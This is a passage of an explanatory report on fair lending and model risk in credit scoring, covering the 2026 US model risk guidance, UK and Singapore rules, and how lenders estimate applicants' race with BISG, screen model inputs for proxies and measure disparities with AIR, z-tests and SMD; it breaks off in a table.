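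If the bank buys the model from a vendor, the vendor may refuse to hand over the code or the training data. The bank still has to understand the design and compare the predictions with its own loans. Fair lending law gives it another reason to do so. Black and colleagues point out that the law's duties fall on institutions that lend to consumers, not on companies that sell credit scores.

Internal auditors do not repeat the validation, but check that it happened, that it was rigorous and that someone fixed the problems it found.

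### The US guidance of April 2026

For fifteen years US banks organised these checks around SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC announced the new guidance in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

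The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software that does not rely on such theory. The 2011 definition did not require complexity. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks reassess their model inventories, since some tools may no longer need full treatment.

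A bank that follows this advice could lose track of decisions that matter for discrimination. The car-loan score is a model, but a rule that refuses anyone earning less than $25,000 probably isn't, and the rule may produce a wider gap between groups than the score. The $60,000 minimum for home loans in the examination manual is such a rule. Fair lending staff therefore need a list of every rule that affects an applicant, whether or not it counts as a model.

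The 2026 guidance defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". The 2011 text referred to adverse consequences generally and included damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 guidance does not mention discrimination. A bank can bring it in by counting lawsuits and settlements as financial consequences, but it would then measure the harm by its own costs rather than by what refused applicants lose.

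This affects the risk rating. Under the guidance, a bank judges a model's materiality by its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on it, measured for instance by portfolio size) and its purpose. It then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which depends on such things as complexity, assumptions and data quality. Suppose the bank also makes emergency loans averaging $2,000 and has $40 million of them outstanding. That is less than 0.1% of its assets, so it may give the model that approves them a low exposure rating. But the loans went to 20,000 people, and if the bank approves two applicants in five, it refused another 30,000. The model's purpose could push the rating up, because the agencies regard models that manage financial risk as riskier. A validator concerned with losses could still reasonably spend little time on it, while a fair lending officer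 could not. A bank that uses one rating for both validation and fair lending review will tend to under-check such models for discrimination.

The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. An appendix to that guidance, "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues", covered fair lending alongside the statistical quality of a score. The new guidance has no equivalent. Examiners can still use the interagency manual to look for disparate treatment, but they no longer have an OCC text that covers a scoring model's soundness and fairness together.

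The agencies kept the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. In 2011 they called these requirements competence, incentives and influence, and gave detailed advice on separate reporting lines and pay. They now say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

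The case for that change is reasonable, because a small team may have only two people who understand a model, and a validator who reports to a separate boss but only ticks boxes adds nothing. But a validator whose boss earns a bonus from the launch will find it hard to recommend a delay, and the agencies mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict that a bank should manage. If a bank merges the two groups, its examiner or auditor could ask for examples of models that the validators stopped or changed.

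The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion. A smaller bank may still need it if it uses many complex models. ECOA has no size threshold, so a $5 billion bank has the same duties not to discriminate as before. The guidance does not cover most nonbank lenders because these agencies do not supervise them.

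The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to manage it under their general risk practices. An ordinary machine-learning credit score is therefore within scope, but a language model that reads applicants' bank statements is not. The boundary is less clear if the language model extracts an income figure and passes it to the score. A validator who has to assess the quality of the score's inputs then has good reason to test the language model too, including for errors that are more common with some groups' documents. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

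The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because the agencies' 2021 rules on guidance, which the footnote cites, already contained the same principle. The change may matter more inside the bank, where a validator who wants to delay a launch can no longer easily argue that the examiner will object and has to rely on the bank's own policy. That policy is worth reading closely, especially if the bank has rewritten it since April.

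### Britain and Singapore

In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority takes a wider view of model risk. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and it does not exclude generative AI. Its definition of model risk covers breaches of law and damage to reputation as well as financial loss, so unlawful discrimination counts directly. The regulator expects developers to ensure that their data contain no inappropriate bias, and validators to be independent of the developers. It also expects the bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and under UK rules it can hold that person to account.

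Singapore's regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), started with ethics and added risk management later. It issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to the law firm Linklaters. Under the fairness principles, a firm should be able to justify any AI-driven decision that systematically disadvantages a group, and any use of personal attributes as inputs. US law is stricter about inputs because it bars lenders from using race in a credit score, whatever the justification.

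MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out. MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

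Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the guidelines' key expectations. Institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and cover AI bought from others. They may scale the effort to the risk. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability from 7 October 2028. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of the firm.

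MAS meant the guidelines to complement the 2018 principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a note on the November 2025 draft. The draft asked firms to define fair outcomes and set controls to achieve them, so a firm cannot meet the expectation just by showing that its model predicts well.

Bird & Bird's *Singapore* summarises the draft as proposing to rate AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, urged MAS not to make complexity a main factor, arguing that risk depends on how a firm uses AI and what could go wrong. The association is largely right about discrimination, since a one-line rule that rejects loan applicants who rent can harm more people than a neural network that sorts the bank's post. But complexity does affect how likely a checker is to find the problem.

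MAS has gone further on independence than the US agencies now do. In its 2024 review of banks, it described independent validation or review of higher-risk AI before deployment as good practice, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings.

### How lenders organise the discrimination checks

Official guidance contains little information about who carries out discrimination checks, and US supervisors keep their examinations confidential. Black and colleagues' interviews are the first empirical account. They approached more than 100 practitioners, and 35 from dozens of organisations took part: 11 engineers, ten vendors and other third parties, seven lawyers and seven regulators, each classified by the role that fitted them best. After a pilot with six people, they wrote different questions for each role and interviewed participants for up to an hour.

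One member of the team coded each transcript and another reviewed the coding. The team did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, because it regards coding as interpretation. The sample includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and the interviews took place before the CFPB finalised its 2026 rule. The interviews are good evidence of which arrangements existed at some larger lenders, but not of how common each one was.

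Everyone at a lender subject to fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit. Many said their firm first sorts models by risk, as validators do, but judges that risk mostly by how directly the model affects a consumer. Models that approve or price loans get a full disparate-impact analysis, and others get a lighter review.

This sorting could miss models used earlier in the process. If one model estimates income and another uses that estimate to decide on the loan, the income model doesn't make decisions about applicants directly, but its errors affect every loan decision. Some firms also do much less checking. One lawyer's firm often did not test conventional models that used ordinary credit data, partly because staff were unsure what they would change in response.

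### The wall between builders and demographic data

Many of the lenders in the study let only the second line see race and sex data, or estimates of them, and kept the data from the people who build models. At some firms the builders could not see the test results either. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model after a bad result but weren't allowed to see the analysis, so they did not know what to change.

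The main argument for the wall is the ban on disparate treatment. A builder who never has race data can't put race into a model, by accident or on purpose, and a bank can use its access records to prove that a builder never had the data much more easily than it can prove the builder's intent. The wall also supports independence, because builders who could see the test might adjust the model until it passed.

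However, people on both sides of the wall said it made models harder to fix. The arrangement worked tolerably with small scorecards, which a team could rebuild quickly. With large machine-learning models, the fair lending team needs a long explanation before it can run the test, and each failed result starts another round of guessing. One vendor said a lender would need two complete modelling teams. Another interviewee, who wanted data scientists to consider fairness from the start, said they left the company partly because of the wall.

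The wall between the fair lending team and the model builders also protects the lender less than it appears to, because discrimination law applies to the lender as a whole. If the fair lending team asks for a new model because Black applicants do badly under the old one, the lender has acted on racial results, whether or not the builders saw them. The wall is good evidence that race is not an input, but much weaker evidence about why the lender chose one model over another, which is the question that *Ricci* raises.

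The CFPB's 2026 rule somewhat strengthens the argument for a wall, because it removes one legal defence for acting on racial results. It also weakens the argument for a well-staffed fair lending team behind the wall.

Some lenders were trying intermediate arrangements. In one, the first line finishes building the best-performing model before running the disparate-impact test as a separate step. This keeps the order of work clear and lets the people who understand the model see the test result.

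Another lender gave its model builders an automatic bias estimator, a tool that reports some information about disparities without revealing anyone's race. A lawyer there explained that the lender capped the number of runs because somebody who ran 150 versions through the tool could work back towards the demographic information. With a 40-input model, for example, a builder could remove each input in turn and see how the disparity changed, which would show which inputs are most closely associated with race. The builder could then use the remaining 110 runs to try many combinations that narrow the disparity.

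A cap also has a statistical benefit. After many attempts on the same applicants, the smallest gap found will be partly due to luck and will probably widen with new applicants. The second line can guard against this by running the final test on data that the builders' tool never used.

But a tight cap also rules out thorough searches for a less discriminatory model, some of which compare thousands of candidates. A lender that wants both the cap and a thorough search will have to leave the search to the second line or to software that does not show builders the results of each run. In either case, a reviewer can check the separation between builders and the demographic data by asking for the log of runs and the list of people with access to the data.

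### Who has the final say

At many of the lenders, the fair lending team could only advise. Its staff often had to argue with the model risk team, whose job is to protect the model's performance, before the business side decided how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. A vendor described this question as a major source of frustration. An engineer said that company policy allows an executive to reject a less discriminatory model as not worth the cost and accept the legal risk.

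Lawyers usually advise, but the decision belongs to managers, who are responsible for a loan book's profits. One lawyer in the study did not think that lenders have to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a disparity. The law partly supports this, since the effects test requires lenders to adopt an alternative only if it serves the business need about as well. But the executive accepts the legal risk on the bank's behalf, while refused applicants bear the harm and never learn that another model was available.

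The arrangement also falls short of the agencies' idea of effective challenge, which requires people with enough standing to get a model changed. Some fair lending staff made up for their lack of authority with moral appeals. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the firm was doing. A bank could give the team more influence without giving it a veto by requiring any executive who overrules it to sign a written explanation and by sending the disagreement to a committee outside the lending business.

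## Obtaining data on protected groups and screening the inputs

To compare approval rates for Black and White applicants, a fair lending team must know or estimate each applicant's race. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for this information. Regulation B generally forbids other US lenders from asking, so they test for racial disparities using estimates, and any error in the estimates carries over into the test. They use the same estimates to screen a model's inputs for proxies for race.

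### What a US lender may ask

A lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. For credit other than mortgages, the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept this ban, which covers recording these characteristics as well as asking about them.

The ban does not cover every protected characteristic. A lender usually has an applicant's date of birth, so it can measure gaps between age groups directly. It may also ask about immigration status, and it may invite applicants to choose a title such as Ms. or Mr., as long as the form says this is optional.

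The main exception is for loans secured on the applicant's home, where federal law requires lenders to ask about race, ethnicity and sex. An applicant for an unsecured $10,000 kitchen loan can still bring a disparate-impact claim, but the lender generally may not ask applicants for the information that would let it measure a disparity by race.

Business lending will get its own exception. Lenders must collect data on applications from small businesses from 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The CFPB raised the threshold, so the requirement applies only to lenders that make at least 1,000 small business loans a year. The first reports are due by June 2029, according to the National Law Review.

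Any other lender can ask about race only as part of a self-test. It must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking in order to monitor its compliance with ECOA, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. If it plans to fill in missing answers from appearance or surname, it must tell them that too.

The self-test exception became harder to use in July 2026. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* requires a self-test to be designed and used specifically to determine compliance with ECOA. Because the Bureau no longer recognises disparate impact under ECOA, a car lender that asks about race to comply with New Jersey's disparate-impact rule may fall outside the exception, unless a state regulation or order requires it to collect the data. The lender could argue that it is looking for disparate treatment,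 but it would need records showing that this was its purpose from the start.

The legal privilege for self-tests is also limited. It applies only if the lender takes corrective action when a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, and the lender loses it by showing the results to a government agency or using them as a defence. It does not cover lawsuits brought only under state law, such as a disparate-impact claim over a car loan.

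### Estimating race from a name and an address

Most lenders that test for racial disparities use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities in care. It uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. The CFPB used it in a 2013 enforcement case against Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support large penalties.

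The formula, as given by Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s the surname and g the area where the person lives. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

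Suppose there are only two groups, and an applicant for the car loan has a surname shared by people who are 30% Black and 70% White. The applicant's area has 0.04% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents.

1. For Black, multiply 0.30 by 0.0004 to get 0.00012.
2. For White, multiply 0.70 by 0.0001 to get 0.00007.
3. Add the two to get 0.00019.
4. Divide 0.00012 by 0.00019. The applicant has a 63% estimated chance of being Black.

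The surname alone pointed to a White applicant, and the address reversed the estimate.

It is easy to use the wrong figure for the address. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million White residents, the area in the example has 16,000 Black and 20,000 White residents, so it is 44% Black. Multiplying the surname shares by this local mix would give an estimate of 26%, which is wrong because it counts the national White majority twice, once in each figure. The calculation can also correctly start from the local mix and then adjust for how common the surname is within each group. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of local elections in Los Angeles, describes it in that order.

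The method assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. That is often false, for instance when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

A variant called BIFSG adds the first name. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the estimate rises from 63% to 77%. BIFSG also assumes that, within a group, first names are unrelated to surnames or addresses.

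The lender then has to decide how to use a figure like 63%. It can label the applicant Black, because that is the most likely group. It can leave the applicant out, because the figure falls below a threshold such as 80%. Or it can give the applicant a weight of 0.63 in the Black group and 0.37 in the White group. The choice can change the measured disparity considerably. Chen and colleagues, whose work Xin and colleagues review, found that the results were highly sensitive to the threshold.

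### How wrong the estimates are

Some southern states record voters' race, so researchers can check the estimates against what people reported. BISG put 15.1% of Florida voters in the wrong group, according to *STRATA* (2025), a paper that proposes a rival method.

Xin and colleagues ran BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters and gave each voter the most likely label. About 81% of the labels were right, but error rates differed by group. The method labelled 140,072 Black voters as White, nearly a third of all Black voters in the data, and 82,036 White voters as Black. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were correctly labelled. It correctly labelled only 57% of Asian voters. Credit applicants differ from voters, so these rates may not apply to a lender's customers.

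Wrong race labels usually make a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. A quarter of the applicants labelled Black are White, and a tenth of those labelled White are Black. If the mislabelled applicants are approved at the same rate as others of their actual race, the approval rate is 55% for the "Black" label and 68% for the "White" label. The lender would measure a gap of 13 percentage points when the real one is 20.

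In practice, the mislabelled people are often not typical of their group. The Black applicants whom the method labels White tend to live in mostly White areas, which may be richer. Suppose the lender approves 60% of these applicants, 45% of other Black applicants, and 50% of the White applicants whom the method labels Black. The true approval rates are still 50% for Black applicants and 70% for White applicants, but the measured gap is now 24 points instead of 20.

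Researchers have found that BISG can overstate or understate disparities. Two studies of mortgages, where lenders know applicants' race, found that it overstated them. In small-business lending, Greenwald and colleagues judged owners' race from images and found that BISG errors biased approval gaps by up to 43%, in that case making them look smaller.

Xin and colleagues found both effects in one dataset. They matched the North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. With reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. If the labelling errors had been random, the gap measured with estimated labels would have shrunk to $1.71, but it was $3.42. For Hispanic voters, the estimated labels slightly understated the gap. After controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated labels still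 overstated the gap for Black voters, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 for reported race. Because both the premiums and the race estimates vary by ZIP code, the study probably exaggerates the error for a lender whose decisions don't depend on location.

### Newer methods, and what none of them can fix

Some papers improve the estimates themselves. The Census surname table omits rare names, so standard BISG uses a generic guess for them. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces that guess with a prediction from a model trained on the names in the table. *ℓBISG* (2026) uses lists of names associated with particular groups. Higher overall accuracy may not help much, though. *STRATA* argues that the aim should be to reduce one specific error, labelling minority applicants as members of the majority.

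Another approach leaves race uncertain and corrects the estimated disparity. BIRDiE, by McCartan and colleagues, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other known factors are accounted for. This is more plausible for a scoring model that does not use names than for a loan officer who sees them. The assumption could still fail if surnames reflect differences within a group, such as those between Chinese and Indian families, who are both counted as Asian.

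Kallus and colleagues showed that names and addresses alone generally cannot determine the exact size of a disparity. Suppose a lender approved 60 of 100 applicants, each with an estimated 63% chance of being Black. About 63 of the applicants are Black and 37 are White. The approvals could include all the White applicants and only 23 of the Black ones, or 60 Black applicants and no White ones. The Black approval rate could be anything from 37% to 95%. The range is narrower if most applicants have estimates close to 0% or 100%.

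A small gap measured with BISG is weak evidence that a model treats groups alike. A bank that also makes mortgages can run BISG on its mortgage applicants, compare the resulting gap with the one based on reported race, and use the difference as a rough guide to the error in its car-loan estimates. The file should also record the version of the Census data, the threshold, and how many applicants the method could not match.

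Lenders test much less for characteristics other than race and sex. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms mostly tested for those two and were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the rest, because regulators seemed satisfied.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

European lenders can usually measure gaps by age and sex, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats both as ordinary personal data. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among its "special categories", which organisations may not process without a specific exception such as explicit consent. The restriction also covers estimates, such as guessing an applicant's ethnic origin from a surname, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait get the same protection.

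EU law forbids indirect ethnic discrimination in lending but makes it hard for lenders to detect. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. A lender that only uses a vendor's credit score cannot rely on that provision, because the vendor is the provider.

An amendment published in July 2026 extended this legal basis to AI models and systems more broadly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias, and any processing must be strictly necessary. A lender must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) would be enough. If not, it must replace names with codes, control who has access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time.

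The exception applies only to AI, so a lender that tries to avoid the Act's duties by classing its old logistic-regression scorecard as too basic to be AI would probably lose this way of testing it. Lenders that can use the exception still have to obtain the data. No EU-wide table links surnames to ethnic origin, so most would have to ask applicants, who may refuse.

### Reviewing the inputs one at a time

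Lenders also check a model's inputs, partly to avoid disparate treatment through a proxy. A vendor told Black and colleagues that most firms start with a qualitative review, in which a reviewer removes any protected characteristic from the list of inputs and asks whether each remaining input is "intuitively related to credit worthiness".

Of three candidate inputs for the car-loan model, missed payments in the past two years pass review easily. The number of addresses in five years is less clear, because frequent moves may signal unstable income but are also more common among renters. The applicant's email provider may predict default, but nobody can explain why except through age or income. A determined modeller can think of a plausible reason for almost any input, so the reviewer should write the reason down before seeing how much the input improves the model.

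The simplest quantitative test is the correlation between an input and the estimated probability of belonging to a protected group. Lenders may look for inputs that are highly correlated with a protected characteristic. But a lawyer complained to Black and colleagues that regulators had given no concrete metrics for discrimination testing, so each lender has to choose its own cut-off.

Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose most members of one group have either no credit cards or six, in equal numbers, and most members of the other have three. The averages are the same and the correlation is zero, but the number of cards reveals the group almost perfectly. A predictability test catches this. The team trains a small model to guess the group from the input and reports its AUC, where 0.5 means the input predicts the group no better than chance.

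Neither test can settle whether an input is a proxy in the narrower sense, meaning that it predicts repayment only through its link with the group. Income, for example, is correlated with race in the US but also affects whether a borrower can repay. To identify a proxy in this sense, the team has to check whether the input still predicts default within each group. Suppose people in group A default 12% of the time and people in group B 6%, whatever phone plan they have. If 80% of prepaid-plan users belong to group A, and 20% of everyone else does, prepaid users default 10.8% of the time and the others 7.2%. The phone plan therefore predicts default across all borrowers but not within either group. The check is less reliable when race is estimated, because mislabelled people make such an input look mildly predictive within groups as well.

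A regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often sort inputs into three lists. Red inputs are barred from models, yellow inputs need further analysis, and green inputs have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Repayment history would normally be green. The average default rate at an applicant's college, an input at issue in the Earnest settlement, belongs on the yellow list at best.

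Lists that classify inputs by name save time, but a name may not show what data an input combines. For example, a vendor may sell a single "stability score" based on address changes, phone plan and employer. A reviewer who marks that score green as one input approves all three components without examining them.

### Inputs that reveal a group together

Reviewing inputs one at a time can also miss a set of inputs that jointly identify a group. Suppose that in group A, everyone in the north of a city rents and everyone in the south owns, while in group B, everyone in the north owns and everyone in the south rents. If half of each group lives in the north, then half of each group rents, so neither input alone is correlated with the group and each has an AUC of 0.5. Together, the two inputs identify every applicant's group. A traditional scorecard that adds up points would miss this pattern,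 but a machine-learning model can find it.

More often, many inputs that are each weakly related to the group predict it well together. Take two groups of equal size and 25 yes-or-no inputs, and suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would answer yes to each. Each input has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group, and predicting the group from that input alone is right 60% of the time. If the inputs are independent within each group, predicting from the majority answer across all 25 is right about 85% of the time. Real inputs overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a screen with a correlation cut-off of 0.3 would pass all 25.

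The remedy is to train a model to predict the group from all the inputs at once. This test can mislead when the group labels come from BISG, which bases them partly on the applicant's address. Any input based on location will then help to predict the label, even if it is only weakly related to the person's actual race.

A high joint AUC also does not prove that the credit model uses the information. The team can test this more directly by checking how well the credit score predicts the group, and whether it still does so among applicants with similar income, debts and repayment history. If it does, the team can remove inputs one by one to see which ones account for the link, then repeat the qualitative review on those inputs as a set.

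## Measuring disparities in approvals, prices and errors

Once a fair lending team has sorted past applicants into groups, it can run their applications through the model and compare the results. Suppose 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, the protected group, apply for the $10,000 loan. The model approves 4,800 applicants from group A (60%) and 900 from group B (45%). The team can measure this gap in several ways, and a model may look acceptable on one and bad on another.

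### The gap in approvals

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) divides the protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's:

AIR = approval rate of B / approval rate of A = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Some lenders also use the marginal effect, which gives the gap in percentage points:

marginal effect = approval rate of B − approval rate of A = −15 points

A team can calculate it directly, as here, or with a regression that holds factors such as income constant.

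A lender that approves 6% of group A and 4.5% of group B also has an AIR of 0.75, but its marginal effect is only 1.5 points. When a lender approves nearly everyone, the AIR can make a large difference in refusal rates look small. US mortgage lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants in 2018 and 2019 (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, 2024). These rates give an AIR of about 0.9, even though lenders refused Black applicants more than twice as often.

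An AIR near 1 can also result from treating everyone worse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a correction that brought the ratio of predicted default rates for partnerships and corporations close to 1. The correction did this by raising the predicted rate for every type of business from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% defaulted. A reviewer should ask for the rates used to calculate any ratio.

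### Whether the gap could be luck

Two groups with the same underlying chance of approval will rarely have exactly the same approval rate. The z-test compares the measured gap with the gaps that luck alone would usually produce:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the approval rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate, 57%. The denominator is 1.24 percentage points, so z is 15 / 1.24, or about 12, which for practical purposes rules out luck. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above about 2, because luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

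Suppose a small lender has 160 applicants in group A and 40 in group B, and approves 96 and 18 of them. The approval rates are still 60% and 45% and the AIR is 0.75, but z is only about 1.7. If both groups had the same underlying approval rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly 9% of the time. Four more approvals in group B would have raised the AIR to 0.92. The lender has too few applicants to show that its model is fair, but it could combine several quarters of applications and test again.

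If a very large lender approves 60% of 80,000 applicants in group A and 59% of 20,000 in group B, the gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.6), although the AIR is 0.98. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a hiring study, focused on the ratio because even minor gaps become statistically significant with thousands of people.

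Lenders therefore usually check both whether luck could explain the gap (statistical significance) and whether the gap is large enough to matter (practical significance). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a hiring process as having an adverse impact only if the gap is significant in both senses. It also reports results under a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests. A lender that compares many groups across many products needs a similar adjustment, because one in twenty comparisons will look significant by luck alone.

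The z-test also assumes that the group labels are right. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the true AIR for Black applicants was known to be 86.9%. A common method based on estimated race was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, and the usual methods made the AIR look closer to 1 than it was. An error that large could make an AIR appear to meet any of the thresholds lenders use when the true value falls below it.

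### Where the 0.8 and 0.9 thresholds come from

The 0.8 threshold comes from hiring guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Lenders, however, usually compare each group with White or male applicants, who may not have the highest approval rate. If a lender approves 66% of Asian, 60% of White and 50% of Black applicants, the AIR for Black applicants is 0.83 against White applicants and 0.76 against Asian applicants. Because the ratio depends on the comparison group, the file should name that group.

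The rule is now being removed from employment regulation. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported in December that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the Commission had said that its plan would not affect how other agencies apply them. The guidelines never bound lenders, so rescinding them does not change lenders' legal duties.

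The 0.9 threshold comes from lenders' own practice. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the lending company Upstart under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups. In its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the firm treated an AIR below 0.90 as practically significant and said many financial institutions did the same. It argued that an automated credit model justifies a stricter threshold than a hiring test, because a modeller can change an input and predict fairly precisely how defaults and approvals will change. This makes it easier to search for a better model, so a smaller gap is enough to justify the search.

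Neither threshold is law in lending, and regulators have set no metric for discrimination tests. The example's AIR of 0.75 fails both thresholds but does not by itself prove a violation.

An AIR above 0.9 does not guarantee legal safety either. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large enough to matter in practice. Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* illustrates the split with a policy that causes a 1% disparity. The appeals court in Boston held in 2014 that a plaintiff need not show practical significance. The one in San Francisco said in 2021 that practical significance plays a role, and the one in New York rejected a claim in 1991 because the gap, though statistically significant, was small. If the lender approved 60% of group A and 55.8% of group B, its AIR would be 0.93, but z would be about 3.4, which might be enough for step one of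 the effects test in a Boston court.

### Gaps in price

The AIR works only for yes-or-no decisions. For interest rates and credit limits, lenders use the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average outcome of B − average outcome of A) / standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation measures how widely the outcome varies across all applicants. If approved borrowers pay an average interest rate of 14% in group A and 15% in group B, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the SMD is 0.20. Relman Colfax treated an SMD above 0.30 as practically significant, so this gap would fall below its threshold, even though the typical borrower in group B would pay about $175 more in interest over three years.

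The SMD shrinks as rates become more spread out, so a lender that also serves very risky borrowers at very high rates can have a lower SMD for the same gap. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the SMD would fall to 0.10, but the extra $175 would not change. Reviewers should therefore also ask for the gap in dollars.

Relman Colfax used these measures together in its test of Upstart. The firm assigned the same loan amount and term to all applicants from the first quarter of 2021, so that differences in what they requested could not affect the result. It then ran them through the risk model, the pricing step and the final approval decision. Black and female applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also paid somewhat higher interest rates, with every SMD below 0.30.

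The test left out applicants who failed the minimum requirements, such as a credit score, of every bank that lent through Upstart. That made sense for judging Upstart's model, but a lender that left out applicants who failed its own rules could miss its widest gap between groups. Relman Colfax did compare the applicant pool before and after applying the banks' rules and found that each group's share was very similar.

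### Whether to adjust for credit risk

Relman Colfax did not adjust these gaps for differences in applicants' credit risk. Suppose the model in the example approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, whatever their group. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B have long histories, the overall approval rates are 60% and 45%. A regression that controls for credit history will find no gap between the groups.

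If loan officers made these decisions, the result would be reassuring because it would suggest that they treated similar people alike. For a model, it can mislead, because a challenger may object to the use of credit history itself. Relman Colfax warned that analysts who control for common credit criteria can wrongly assume that no fairer alternative exists.

Controlling for nothing is also a mistake if the question is whether similar people got similar decisions. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes both omitted-variable bias, which comes from controlling for too few factors, and included-variable bias, which comes from controlling for too many.

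In 1993 the economist Gary Becker proposed a way around this choice, an outcome test that compares how often approved borrowers in each group repay. If a lender approves minority applicants only when they are exceptionally safe, those it approves will default less often than other borrowers. But averages can mislead here too. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%. Half of its approved borrowers in group A have a 2% risk and half an 8% risk, so 5% of them default. In group B a quarter have a 2% risk and three quarters an 8% risk, so 6.5% default, even though everyone faced the same cut-off. If the lender then illegally refused two thirds of group B's 8% applicants, the group's default rate would fall to 5%, and the test would show no difference between the groups despite the discrimination. A later method, the threshold test, is designed to fix this by estimating each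 group's spread of risk and its cut-off together.

### Errors about people who would have repaid

Approval rates don't distinguish applicants who would have repaid from those who would not. Suppose the model in the example puts each applicant in a lower band, with an estimated 5% chance of default, or an upper band, with an estimated 25% chance. Suppose also that the lender approves only the lower band and that both estimates are correct for both groups.

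| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (5% default risk) | 4,800 | 900 |
| Refused (25% default risk) | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| Would repay | 6,960 | 1,680 |
| Would repay and approved | 4,560 (65.5%) | 855 (50.9%) |
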